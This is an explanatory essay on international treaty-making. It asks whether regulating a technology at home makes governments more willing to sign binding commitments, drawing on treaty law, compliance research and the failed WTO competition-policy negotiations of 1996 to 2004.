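# When Governments Accept Binding International Commitments on Technologies They Do Not Yet Regulate

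## What is a binding commitment, and what counts as regulating at home?

Governments make treaties about trade, pollution, weapons and technology, sometimes after decades of regulating the same matter at home and sometimes before they have any national rules on it. Sometimes they refuse to make a treaty at all. Experience of regulating at home does not reliably predict which they will do. In 2003 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements, declined to open negotiations on binding rules for competition law, the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. Some members had enforced competition law for decades, though others had little or no experience of it. In 1967, by contrast, states accepted in Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* that private activities in space would require "authorization and continuing supervision"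 by a government, although hardly any private companies were active in space at the time.

The terms "binding commitment" and "regulating at home" need clear definitions before we can judge how much domestic regulation explains about what governments will sign. States can commit themselves more or less firmly and regulate more or less seriously.

### From signature to national law

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state owes other states under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. States usually make such commitments by treaty, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". An agreement is binding if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, and its title is only weak evidence of that. The United Nations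 Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duties. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is an example, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

Suppose that negotiators have agreed on a text. Signature comes next, and for most large treaties it does not yet bind anyone to the contents. Where a treaty is subject to ratification, a signatory takes on one thin duty in the meantime: it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can shed even that by making clear that it does not intend to join. (Routine agreements between two states are often different. There a signature can do the whole job.)

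Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. The act is directed at other states and usually consists of depositing a document with an agreed custodian. It is easy to confuse with the parliamentary vote that may come before it. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

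A treaty with many parties typically enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it, and sometimes these must include certain kinds of state. This can take years. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. It now has 119 parties by the United Nations count. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the Treaty Collection published its guide in 1999. A state that stays out of a treaty is not bound by its rules, unless one of them later becomes general custom.

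A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the legal effect of a provision for that state. It may not do so if the treaty forbids reservations or if the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are also reciprocal under the United Nations convention, so if one party exempts itself from a duty to share inspection reports, the parties that accept the reservation need not share theirs with it. A party that does not object within twelve months has normally accepted the reservation.

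Many treaties let a party withdraw after a period of notice. Most arms control agreements let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a treaty has no exit clause, the default is that no party may leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

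A state could instead plead that circumstances have changed, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. This test is hard to meet for a fast-moving technology, because negotiators who know that the technology will change can hardly claim later that they did not foresee it.

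The last step is national implementation. Treaties bind states, and in most cases a company has no new duty until its own government creates one. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If a government ratifies a treaty and its parliament then rejects the implementing bill, the state is still in breach.

### Legal force, precision and delegation

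*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international commitments along three dimensions. Obligation, or legal force, means that international law governs the commitment, so other states can make legal claims about it. Precision means that the rule specifies clearly what a state must do in given circumstances. Delegation means that states have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it. A treaty can be high on any one of these and low on the other two, so the common labels "strong" and "weak" don't fully describe it. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

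| Instrument | Legal force | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
| Competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, an action plan from the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
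| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

These are rough codings, and Abbott and colleagues warn against reading them as a strict ranking. Still, the table is enough to correct some common assumptions, such as the idea that vague wording always makes a rule weak. The drafters of the European competition rules could not anticipate every harmful practice, so alongside a specific ban on price-fixing they wrote a general ban on agreements that distort competition. The European courts and the Commission later developed the general ban into a detailed body of law.

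Without a court, vague wording instead leaves interpretation to the states whose conduct the rule is supposed to govern. The labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, obliged its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and it would be hard to show that a government had broken that obligation.

Precision is also different from strictness. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with speed limits. If drivers normally go 50 miles an hour, a sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down, but a precise limit of 55 will not. Likewise, a treaty full of exact numbers can let every party carry on as before.

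A commitment can be legally binding and still require little. The 1990s climate convention obliges parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their national priorities and circumstances. The founding articles of the International Monetary Fund oblige members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies.

A binding commitment has legal consequences even when no court can enforce it. An injured state can demand reparation and take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing equivalent trade concessions. A government that has accepted a legal rule must also defend itself by reference to the text and can no longer simply cite its interests. The legal scholar Guzman points out that states nonetheless routinely leave compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring out of their agreements, although either would make compliance more likely. His explanation is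 that sanctions between states tend to leave both sides worse off, whereas the damages a firm pays for breaking a contract move money from one side to the other with no overall loss. A state may therefore rationally prefer an agreement that is easier to break.

A commitment can therefore be binding without being enforceable, and a binding or enforceable commitment may or may not provide for verification, the means by which parties check on one another.

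Soft law, in the usual narrow sense, consists of declarations, codes and recommended practices that states or agencies adopt but that have no legal force. Abbott and colleagues use "soft" more loosely, to include treaties that are binding but vague. Soft law can be as detailed as a treaty, and it sometimes becomes one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was mainly an aspiration, but a later covenant on civil and political rights made much of the declaration's content legally binding.

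### Degrees of regulation at home

Domestic regulation means legal duties on firms or public bodies within one jurisdiction, backed by an authority that can enforce them. National rules vary too, and many governments describe weaker arrangements as regulation. A hypothetical factory that releases a toxic solvent can illustrate the differences.

1. There are no rules. A neighbour who falls ill might sue under general law, but nothing on the books concerns the solvent.
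2. There is a voluntary code. The manufacturers publish a limit and promise to keep to it. A firm that walks away risks some embarrassment.
3. There is a reporting duty. The factory must tell a ministry how much it releases, and may go on releasing as much as it likes.
4. There is a duty with an enforcing authority. A statute caps the releases, and an agency has the power to inspect and to fine.
5. There is a record of enforcement. The agency has inspected factories, fined some, lost a few cases in court and rewritten the parts of the rule that did not work.

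The difference between having an agency and having a record of regulating is easy to overlook, because the statute may be word for word the same in both cases. An agency with staff, legal powers, expertise and money gives a state regulatory capacity. Regulatory experience is what the state has learned by writing, applying and enforcing its own rules, and a government cannot get it by passing a law. Governments generally learn less at the lower steps, but reporting duties are a partial exception. Although these duties restrain nobody directly, a government can use the reports to learn how large the problem is and who is causing it, which it would want to know before promising other governments to fix it.

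The order is not strict, since a reporting duty backed by heavy fines may change more behaviour than a cap that nobody polices. A state can also sit at different points on the scale for different parts of the same field. A government can prosecute cartels energetically but have no power to stop a merger, or regulate how police use face recognition but have no rule on how companies test the underlying models. The relevant question is therefore whether a country regulates the particular thing that a proposed treaty would cover, rather than whether it "regulates AI" or "regulates chemicals" in general.

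By default, a treaty binds a party across its entire territory, under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A province or an American state may gain experience of regulating a technology through its own statute, but the national government that signs the treaty may have none.

### Willing, able, or neither

A state may stay out of a treaty because it does not want the obligation or because it could not carry it out. These reasons are separate. A government may have an excellent inspectorate and still refuse to join because it does not want foreigners second-guessing its inspectors. Governments without an inspectorate may sign readily, especially if they have no industry for the treaty to constrain.

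A signature is poor evidence that a state is willing to be bound by a treaty or able to comply with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which acts as custodian for several nuclear treaties, states in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* that a signature subject to ratification expresses willingness "to continue the treaty-making process", which falls some way short of willingness to be bound. Ratification is better evidence of willingness, though not conclusive. Abbott and colleagues observe that states expect some formally binding "political treaties" to go unobserved once interests or circumstances change.

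A state's signature does not show that it is able to carry out a treaty. Article 6 of the Vienna Convention provides that every state has the capacity to conclude treaties, but this means the legal power to make the promise. No general rule requires a state to show first that it has a laboratory or a budget, and lacking them is a weak excuse for failing to comply later. A party may plead impossibility if an object indispensable to performing the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, but it is hard to apply that ground to an agency that never had any money.

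A state's refusal to sign a treaty also does not show that it lacks the ability to comply, because it may already do at home everything the treaty would require. The implementing statute, the size of the agency, and what the agency has done with its powers are better evidence of that ability.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and incidents

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards hold it back. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, though legal definitions differ. In a treaty, governments could promise one another that their companies will test models before release, or that incidents will be reported. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons to expect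 difficulties. At the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build these models. Developers had not foreseen how well language models would write computer code. A model's abilities can also grow after release as outsiders train it further, so a test result may go out of date while the model is still in use. Kerry and colleagues conclude that it is too early to consolidate AI governance internationally, and they prefer many overlapping forums. Their argument, made in early 2025, is against centralisation and does not rule out a narrow binding duty on testing or reporting.

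## Why would experience at home change a government's decision?

A government that has regulated a technology at home knows more about it and has more to defend than one that has not. Experience can favour a binding commitment in five ways: the government learns what compliance costs, it builds the capacity to comply, regulated firms have a reason to want foreign rivals bound too, negotiators have definitions they can copy, and officials get to know their foreign counterparts. Experience can also make a commitment less likely, because national rules are hard to change and governments that know what they stand to lose bargain harder.

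### How experience can help

A government that has never regulated a technology has to guess what compliance will cost its firms and its own budget. After running a domestic rule for a few years, it has actual figures. Negotiators write the treaty around these estimates. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states do not negotiate agreements intending to break them in routine situations, so a state that doubts it can comply will resist strict terms. Uncertainty about costs can therefore lead to a looser, more general treaty, or to none at all. Experience can also give a government reason to stay out, if it shows that the rule is too expensive.

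Capacity matters more for some treaties than for others. Chayes and Chayes contrast the 1963 ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere with a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent. Any state, however poor, can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons. To cut sulphur dioxide, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes legislation, detailed regulations and people to enforce them. A state with a working air-pollution agency has already done much of this.

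Even a duty to report can be too much for a state without the administrative machinery to carry it out. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controlled, as it required. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data. Rich countries can have gaps in their controls too. International inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose export controls one would have expected to be among the best.

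Firms that are regulated at home may come to support a treaty. A factory that has paid for filters to meet a domestic rule competes with foreign factories that have not. Its owners might prefer that the government repeal the rule, but if they expect it to last, the next best thing is for their rivals to face it too. Environmental groups may want the same treaty for different reasons. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre has studied this process as the internationalization of domestic regulation.

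But firms can also move to a more lenient country. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and AI companies will have to trade off the risk that companies exploit differences between national rules against the risk that companies face a patchwork of incompatible ones. This may push governments towards common rules within clubs of countries with similar interests. A firm that wants its main competitors bound has little reason to care whether a country where it has no competitors joins.

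Domestic regulation also gives negotiators definitions and procedures they can write into a treaty. An agency that has regulated a solvent for ten years has had to decide what counts as a release, where to put the meter and what to do when the meter breaks. Negotiators without such a record may fall back on phrases that seem clear but are hard to apply. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-ballistic missile defences, for example, required early-warning radars to stand along the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether these complied. It then built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and eventually admitted that this was a breach.

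A definition that works at home may still be useless in a treaty. In the 1980s a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked each proposed missile-defence test against intricate internal rules to make sure it complied with the same treaty. According to Chayes and Chayes, the unit applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and often depended on design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests checked in the same way. A national regulator that can enter a factory and read its files may never have needed a measure that a foreign government could check.

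Finally, regulators get to know one another. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter has written about the networks that officials form across borders, and the political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman have connected a state's regulatory capacity with its influence on international rules. Officials who will later have to run a treaty also have a reason to negotiate one that works. Chayes and Chayes cite the legal scholar Robert Hudec's observation that, for most of the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, its meetings resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it, who would have found it personally embarrassing to break their own rules. But if two agencies already share evidence over the telephone, their governments may see little point in spending years negotiating a treaty.

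### How experience can get in the way

Experience that makes it cheaper for a country to comply with one rule can make it more expensive to comply with another country's rule. Suppose two countries limit the solvent equally strictly, one by its concentration at the chimney and the other by total tonnes a year. Each has trained inspectors, printed forms and won court cases using its own method. Each government may sincerely want a treaty, provided the treaty uses its own method. A country with no rule could adopt either method at about the same cost.

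Daniel Drezner, David Lazer, and Tim Büthe with Walter Mattli have examined how the cost of changing established national rules affects international regulation. Negotiators can reduce that cost by agreeing on the result and letting each party choose its method, but they then lose a common measure, which makes the parties' performance harder to compare.

Well-developed regulation also brings more people into the decision. For the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department drafted the final American position, and nine other bodies, including the Department of Energy and NASA, formally cleared it. Chayes and Chayes suggest that developing countries, which have fewer resources for this kind of coordination, may rely more on the judgement of their representative at the negotiations. Extensive vetting makes it more likely that a government can carry out what it signs, but it also gives every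 agency with a rule to protect a chance to object.

Knowing who would gain from a treaty can also make it harder to negotiate. Oran Young, a political scientist who studies how international regimes form, has argued that uncertainty can make bargaining easier. Negotiators who cannot tell how a rule will affect their country have a reason to look for terms they could accept in any position, but they may hold out for more favorable terms once they know the effects.

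But uncertainty can also make agreement harder. Bradford (2010), in *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails*, attributes part of the failure of the WTO competition talks to uncertainty about who would gain and who would lose, which made it hard to compensate the losers with concessions on other subjects (issue linkage). Uncertainty therefore seems to help most when states want a single rule that is fair to everyone, and least when the deal depends on compensating some of them.

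### A worked example: try it at home, or sign with a way out?

A hypothetical example shows how much knowing the cost of compliance could be worth to a government. A treaty would bring the state benefits worth 5. Compliance would cost either 2 or 10, with equal odds, and the government does not know which. Staying out is worth 0.

If the state signs without knowing the cost of compliance and cannot leave, it gains 3 if the cost is 2 and loses 5 if the cost is 10. The average is −1, so it should refuse. Suppose instead that it can first run a domestic trial, which costs 0.5 and reveals the cost of compliance. It then signs if that cost is 2 and stays out if it is 10. Its average gain is half of 3, minus 0.5, or +1.

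The state could also sign at once and keep the right to leave by paying a penalty *p*. In the good case it stays and gains 3, and in the bad case it leaves and loses *p*, so the average is 1.5 − 0.5*p*. If the penalty is 1, the average is 1, the same as for the trial.

| What the state does | If compliance costs 2 | If compliance costs 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signs blind, with no exit | 3 | −5 | −1 |
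| Runs a trial, then decides | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Signs blind, and can leave for a penalty of 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

If the penalty for leaving is below 1, the state does better to sign without a trial. Between 1 and 3, signing with an exit right is worse than running the trial but still better than refusing. Above 3, a state that cannot run a trial should refuse. Above 5, the exit right is worthless because the state would rather comply, even when compliance is very burdensome, than accept the penalty. The penalty could be a fine, a damaged reputation or the loss of trade concessions.

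So exit rights can replace experience, at least for the state that is deciding. But they also mean that the other parties can no longer count on its promise. Chayes and Chayes note that even a lawful withdrawal may weaken the regime.

The state ends up complying half the time whether it runs a domestic trial first or signs with a right to exit. The trial is still better for the other parties, because they find out whether the state will comply before they rely on its signature. Suppose that they gain 4 if the state complies, but must spend 1 on preparations as soon as it signs. They average 1.5 if the state runs a trial first, because they spend nothing when it stays out. They average only 1 if it signs with an exit right, because half the time they prepare for nothing. A penalty of 1 would close this gap if the departing state paid it to them. A loss of reputation would not, because it hurts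 the departing state without compensating the others.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. They assume that the government cares only about the average outcome, so it gives no extra weight to the risk of disaster. They also assume that the trial reveals the treaty's cost exactly, although in practice a domestic rule may differ from the treaty's. Finally, they assign no value to staying out, even if other states go ahead and the outsider shares the benefits or loses trade.

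The most important assumption is that a state which signs blind learns the treaty's cost at once, before bearing any of it. Suppose instead that costs and benefits arrive evenly over ten years, and that the state needs two years inside the treaty to discover which case it is in. In the bad case it then loses 1 before it can leave, and the average falls to 1 − 0.5*p*. The right to exit is then as good as the trial only if leaving costs nothing. But a realistic trial would also take time and would delay the treaty's benefits, so slow learning does not prove that a trial at home is better.

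The example also ignores the ways experience at home can make joining the treaty harder. If the trial leaves the state with a national system that costs 1 to convert to the treaty's method, the average from the trial drops to 0.5. The exit right is then the better choice at any penalty below 2.

Learning what a treaty will cost can even lead a state to reject one it would otherwise have signed. Suppose a treaty is worth 7 to each of two states but will cost one of them 2 and the other 10. If neither knows which cost it will face and both are equally likely, each expects to gain 1 and both would sign. Once they know, one stands to gain 5 and the other to lose 3. The loser will refuse unless the winner pays it at least 3. The winner could pay that and still gain, but the two would first have to agree on the amount.

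### Do states just sign what they already do?

Suppose a researcher finds that states with their own rules on some matter are more likely to ratify a treaty about it. Those states may have ratified because the treaty required nothing new of them, rather than because experience made them willing.

This possibility is central to a long dispute about whether treaties work. Chayes and Chayes hold that states rarely break treaties on purpose, and that most failures come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or the time it takes to change an economy. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but think this is little evidence of the power of treaties. They compare states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time, which may make no more mistakes than before only because they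 have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply well because they choose easy treaties.

We need to know how much a treaty demands of states. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. The bigger the agreed cut, the more each could gain by cheating, so the longer the retaliation needed to deter it. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

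Their historical evidence is less clear-cut but supports the same conclusion. SALT II, the arms agreement the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. The naval treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington in the early 1920s was far more ambitious, and the parties cheated on it. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which is hard to attribute to a lack of administrative capacity.

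Some later arms treaties made deep cuts without strong enforcement, which is awkward for Downs and colleagues as well. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so it is unclear what Moscow would have done without those treaties. That may be right, but it also shows how hard depth is to measure.

Depth is related to domestic experience because a state's existing law is often the best guess at what it would do without a treaty. The same treaty can therefore be shallow for one party and deep for another. A country that already caps the solvent at the treaty's level gives up almost nothing by ratifying, while a country with no cap takes on the whole burden. Experienced states could then ratify more often even if they had learned nothing from their experience.

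Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for this kind of selection in a commitment that members make to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for current transactions such as imports. Each member decides when to accept and cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. The data cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for states that had not.

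The timing suggests that the treaty had less effect than this implies. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signature, from 70 to 31 per cent. With economic conditions held constant, states in those last four years behaved no differently from states that had already signed. This fits the Fund's usual practice of pressing a member to lift its restrictions first and then urging it to sign.

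Von Stein also tried to account for influences that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The statistical model estimated which states sign, which signatories restrict payments and which non-signatories do, and it allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured influences that made a state more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. Among non-signatories the estimate was −0.34, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment itself had little power to constrain states.

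The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier estimated that signing could make restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, compared with 13 points in von Stein's analysis. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may still face a crisis it did not foresee, and its promise may then keep it from imposing restrictions. It may also lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case part of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty.

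Simmons and Hopkins also object that von Stein's model included a marker for the years after signature, which by construction identifies states that have signed. They argue that this makes the estimates unreliable however much data one collects. When they reran the model assuming no hidden selection, the estimated effect for states one year past their last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 points therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled time.

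Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They found 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, and could match between 42 and 47 of them. They estimated that signing made restrictions 24.2 percentage points less likely in the following year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. The effect was probably not zero, but its size is very uncertain. Matching also controls only for what researchers have measured. They used open capital markets, GATT membership and democracy as signs of political will, which are sensible choices but do not capture everything that could influence a finance minister.

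Neither study tests whether domestic experience leads states to ratify, but both show that many explanations can fit a record in which a government changes policy at home before it signs. Experience explains the signature in only one of them, in which the government tried living without restrictions and found that it could. Perhaps instead a new government believed in open markets and would have both reformed and signed anyway. The government may also have changed its policy in order to sign, or the IMF may have asked for signatures only from countries that had already reformed.

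Even the order of events is not entirely clear. In one of the matched samples, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over the four years before signing, so many of them apparently signed before they had changed much at home.

Better evidence that experience matters would come from governments that adopted a rule without a treaty in mind and changed their negotiating position after seeing the results. If governments learn about a rule's costs from experience, some of them should have become less willing to sign.

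## Why did governments refuse binding competition rules at the WTO?

Between 1996 and 2004, the European Union (EU) and its allies sought binding competition rules at the WTO. Competition policy is not a technology, but the proposal resembled a technology treaty in one important way, because many states were asked to bind themselves in a field where they had no law, or no authority able to apply one. Many developing countries had no competition law until the 1990s (Damro 2012, *Destructive Issue Linkages*), whereas the United States had had one since 1890.

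Most governments that were new to competition law were reluctant to accept binding rules, as we would expect if inexperience explains why governments refuse treaties. But that explanation also implies that governments with long experience of competition law should have been keen, and they were divided.

### From Havana to Cancún

Governments have discussed international rules on cartels and monopolies since the 1940s. The Havana Charter of 1948, which would have created an International Trade Organization, had a chapter on restrictive business practices, an older name for conduct that limits competition. The charter never entered into force, and for almost fifty years afterwards governments adopted only voluntary multilateral rules on competition.

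Rich countries worked on competition policy mainly through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its members had increasingly similar competition laws and issued non-binding recommendations on business practices that affected trade. Developing countries worked through the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which in 1980 released a non-binding set of principles and rules that lawyers call the UN Set. UNCTAD also wrote a non-binding model law for countries drafting their first competition statute.

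The EU wanted binding competition rules, and at its request trade ministers meeting in Singapore in December 1996 set up a WTO working group on trade and competition policy. Its cautious mandate was to study the subject and identify areas that "may merit further consideration". The ministers also took up investment, openness in government procurement, and trade facilitation (simpler procedures at the border). Diplomats came to call these four subjects the Singapore issues.

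Ministers went further at Doha in November 2001, when they launched a new round of trade negotiations. In paragraph 23 of the Doha Declaration, they recognised "the case for a multilateral framework" on competition. They agreed that negotiations would begin after their next conference, on the basis of a decision made there "by explicit consensus" on how to negotiate. They also promised developing countries more technical help (paragraph 24) and listed the subjects the working group should clarify in the meantime (paragraph 25).

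WTO members disagreed about whether they had already committed to negotiate. According to GAO's *World Trade Organization* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, some thought that negotiations were now certain and that ministers only had to decide what kind. Others thought that there would be no negotiations unless every member consented. The WTO decides by consensus, so under the second interpretation any of its 146 members could block negotiations.

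The next conference met in Cancún, Mexico, from 10 to 14 September 2003. The draft declaration gave ministers two alternative paragraphs on competition, one to start negotiations and the other to send the subject back to the working group. Early in the week, 16 developing countries asked for the Singapore issues to go back to Geneva for further discussion. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, eventually indicated he would drop investment and competition, but the conference collapsed without agreement on any major subject.

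On 1 August 2004 the WTO's General Council dropped competition, investment and procurement from the Doha Round and ruled out any "work towards negotiations" on them at the WTO until the round was over. Trade facilitation was the only one of the four Singapore issues that stayed in the round, and negotiations on it later led to an agreement on customs.

### What was on the table

The proposal had become quite mild by the time ministers met in Cancún. The EU had originally wanted members to be able to challenge one another's competition decisions in the WTO's dispute settlement system, which can authorise trade sanctions. The United States rejected this. Annex E of the Cancún draft, which set out the terms for negotiating, exempted the individual decisions of national competition authorities from legal challenge and suggested that members might review one another's policies instead.

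The annex had four main elements. Members would accept core principles of transparency, non-discrimination and procedural fairness, though non-discrimination would cover only general laws, regulations and guidelines. They would cooperate voluntarily against hard-core cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets. They would receive help writing competition laws and building authorities to enforce them. Developing countries would have transition periods, and any member could exempt parts of its economy from its competition law as long as it did so openly.

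An agreement on these lines would have been legally binding but would have delegated little authority to any court. Under some of its most important provisions, cooperation would have been voluntary. At Cancún, governments refused even to start negotiating.

Formally, a government that disliked the final text could still have blocked it. But Bradford observes that bargaining power often outweighs equal votes at the WTO. In the previous round, which ended in 1994, developing countries had accepted an agreement on patents and copyright that they did not want, so they had some reason to think that refusing would be easiest at the start.

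### Four objections from developing countries

Nigeria gave the most comprehensive statement of developing countries' objections, which Damro summarizes in 18 points, at the working group's final meeting in May 2003. Governments often raised several different objections at once: they had no competition law, could not afford a competition authority, wanted to keep their industrial policy, and wanted progress on agriculture. Each objection called for a different remedy, and more regulatory experience would have resolved only some of them.

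A government with no competition law did not know what it would be promising. Many of Nigeria's points were requests for explanation, such as how the rules would treat a law that is neutral on its face but harder on foreign firms in practice, and what members would have to do about confidential information. The EU could answer such questions from decades of its own cases, but most developing countries had no comparable record to check the answers against.

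Inexperience probably explains some of the resistance, but the working group had been studying the subject for six years, with regular submissions from the EU. Perhaps governments learned less from reading about others' competition laws than they would have from having their own. Some may also have kept asking for clarification as a polite way to refuse.

A government that understands what competition law requires may still lack the lawyers and economists its authority would need to prove that a cartel exists. Bradford reports that many developing countries decided for this reason that they were not ready to negotiate. The economists Kol and Winters, whom Damro quotes, argued that competition policy would draw skilled people and political attention away from work that mattered more for development.

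India made a similar argument about countries that were still struggling to carry out their commitments from the previous round. The EU's insistence on negotiating all four Singapore issues together made the problem worse, since each issue would need its own experts. The transition periods and technical help in Annex E partly addressed this. Outside money can train a competition investigator, but in a small civil service the finance ministry may need the same person.

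Industrial policy raised another objection. Nigeria wanted to know how far the proposals would preserve "policy space", a government's freedom to promote economic development in its own way, for instance by favouring selected local industries. A competition rule against discrimination could limit that freedom. Bradford adds that former state monopolies and firms that competed with imports were likely to oppose a strict competition law at home. Annex E allowed exceptions and included a commitment to take industrial policy into account, but governments could not yet tell how generous the final exceptions would be.

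Experience in enforcing competition law would not have removed this objection. After twenty years of enforcement, a government could still want to protect its steel industry, and it would know better than an inexperienced government which clauses might prevent that.

Nigeria also asked what exporting countries would do about export cartels, in which firms agree on prices or divide up markets only for the goods they sell abroad. Many countries with competition laws exempted these cartels because the victims were foreigners. Bradford cites a survey of 55 countries by Levenstein and Suslow. It found explicit exemptions in 17 countries, including the United States, implicit exemptions in 34, including almost all EU members, and none in the other four. Even a government experienced in competition law could notice that developing countries would be building authorities to police firms at home while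 cooperation against cartels from abroad stayed voluntary.

Members were negotiating the Doha Round as a single package, which tied competition rules to the unrelated issue of agriculture. The EU and Japan expected to make concessions on farm trade and wanted talks on the Singapore issues, including competition policy, in return. Some developing countries would discuss those issues only after progress on agriculture. In 1999, trade-distorting support for farmers came to $16.9 billion in the United States and 47.9 billion euros in the EU. A minister holding out for cuts in these subsidies might have had no settled view on cartels.

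Damro concludes that competition would not have survived even if the EU had proposed it alone, without the other Singapore issues. At the May 2003 meeting, an unusually large number of developing countries said that members disagreed too much about competition to start negotiating. In 2004 the General Council kept only one of the four issues, trade facilitation.

That is decent evidence that the EU's package was not the main problem. It does not rule out agriculture, because the farm dispute was present throughout, so Damro's comparison cannot show its effect. A government that hoped to trade its consent for a farm concession would also have said in May that it was not ready. To tell whether these governments were refusing outright or holding out for a large concession, we would need to see how they responded to a good offer. The United States and the EU made a joint farm proposal in August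 2003. Within a week, a new group of some twenty developing countries had answered with a proposal for much deeper subsidy cuts.

### The experienced states disagreed too

The EU's behaviour fits the idea that regulating at home makes governments willing to sign binding international commitments. Its member states had been subject to common, court-enforced competition rules for decades, and Damro thinks it natural that the EU wanted similar rules worldwide. In July 2003 its ministers formally rejected any suggestion of dropping one of the four Singapore issues. A background note of 4 September described a text that clearly launched negotiations as the only satisfactory one. Bradford suggests the EU had a more self-interested motive, because more WTO members were adopting European-style competition laws than American-style ones and a treaty could make that lead permanent.

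For most of this period, the United States was unwilling to accept binding competition rules at the WTO. It had been enforcing competition law for more than a century, much longer than the EU. It preferred bilateral agreements between national agencies and voluntary cooperation through the International Competition Network, a group of competition authorities. According to Bradford, the Justice Department opposed a WTO agreement, while the US Trade Representative's office, which negotiates trade deals, supported one.

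The American position had softened by the time of Cancún. GAO places the United States in a middle group that would negotiate on the Singapore issues if members considered each on its merits. The United States still worried that negotiations "could call into question its enforcement of strong antitrust laws". Damro describes it as more an unreliable partner for the EU than an active opponent. The United States therefore did not cause the talks to fail, but it was lukewarm at best. Lack of experience cannot be the reason, because it had the longest record of any country in competition law.

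Experience in enforcing competition law may even have been part of the reason, because the United States and the European Union had developed different approaches. European officials were readier to intervene against large firms and mergers. In 2001 they blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US authorities had approved it with limited conditions. Both sides saw advantages in common rules, but each wanted those rules to follow its own approach.

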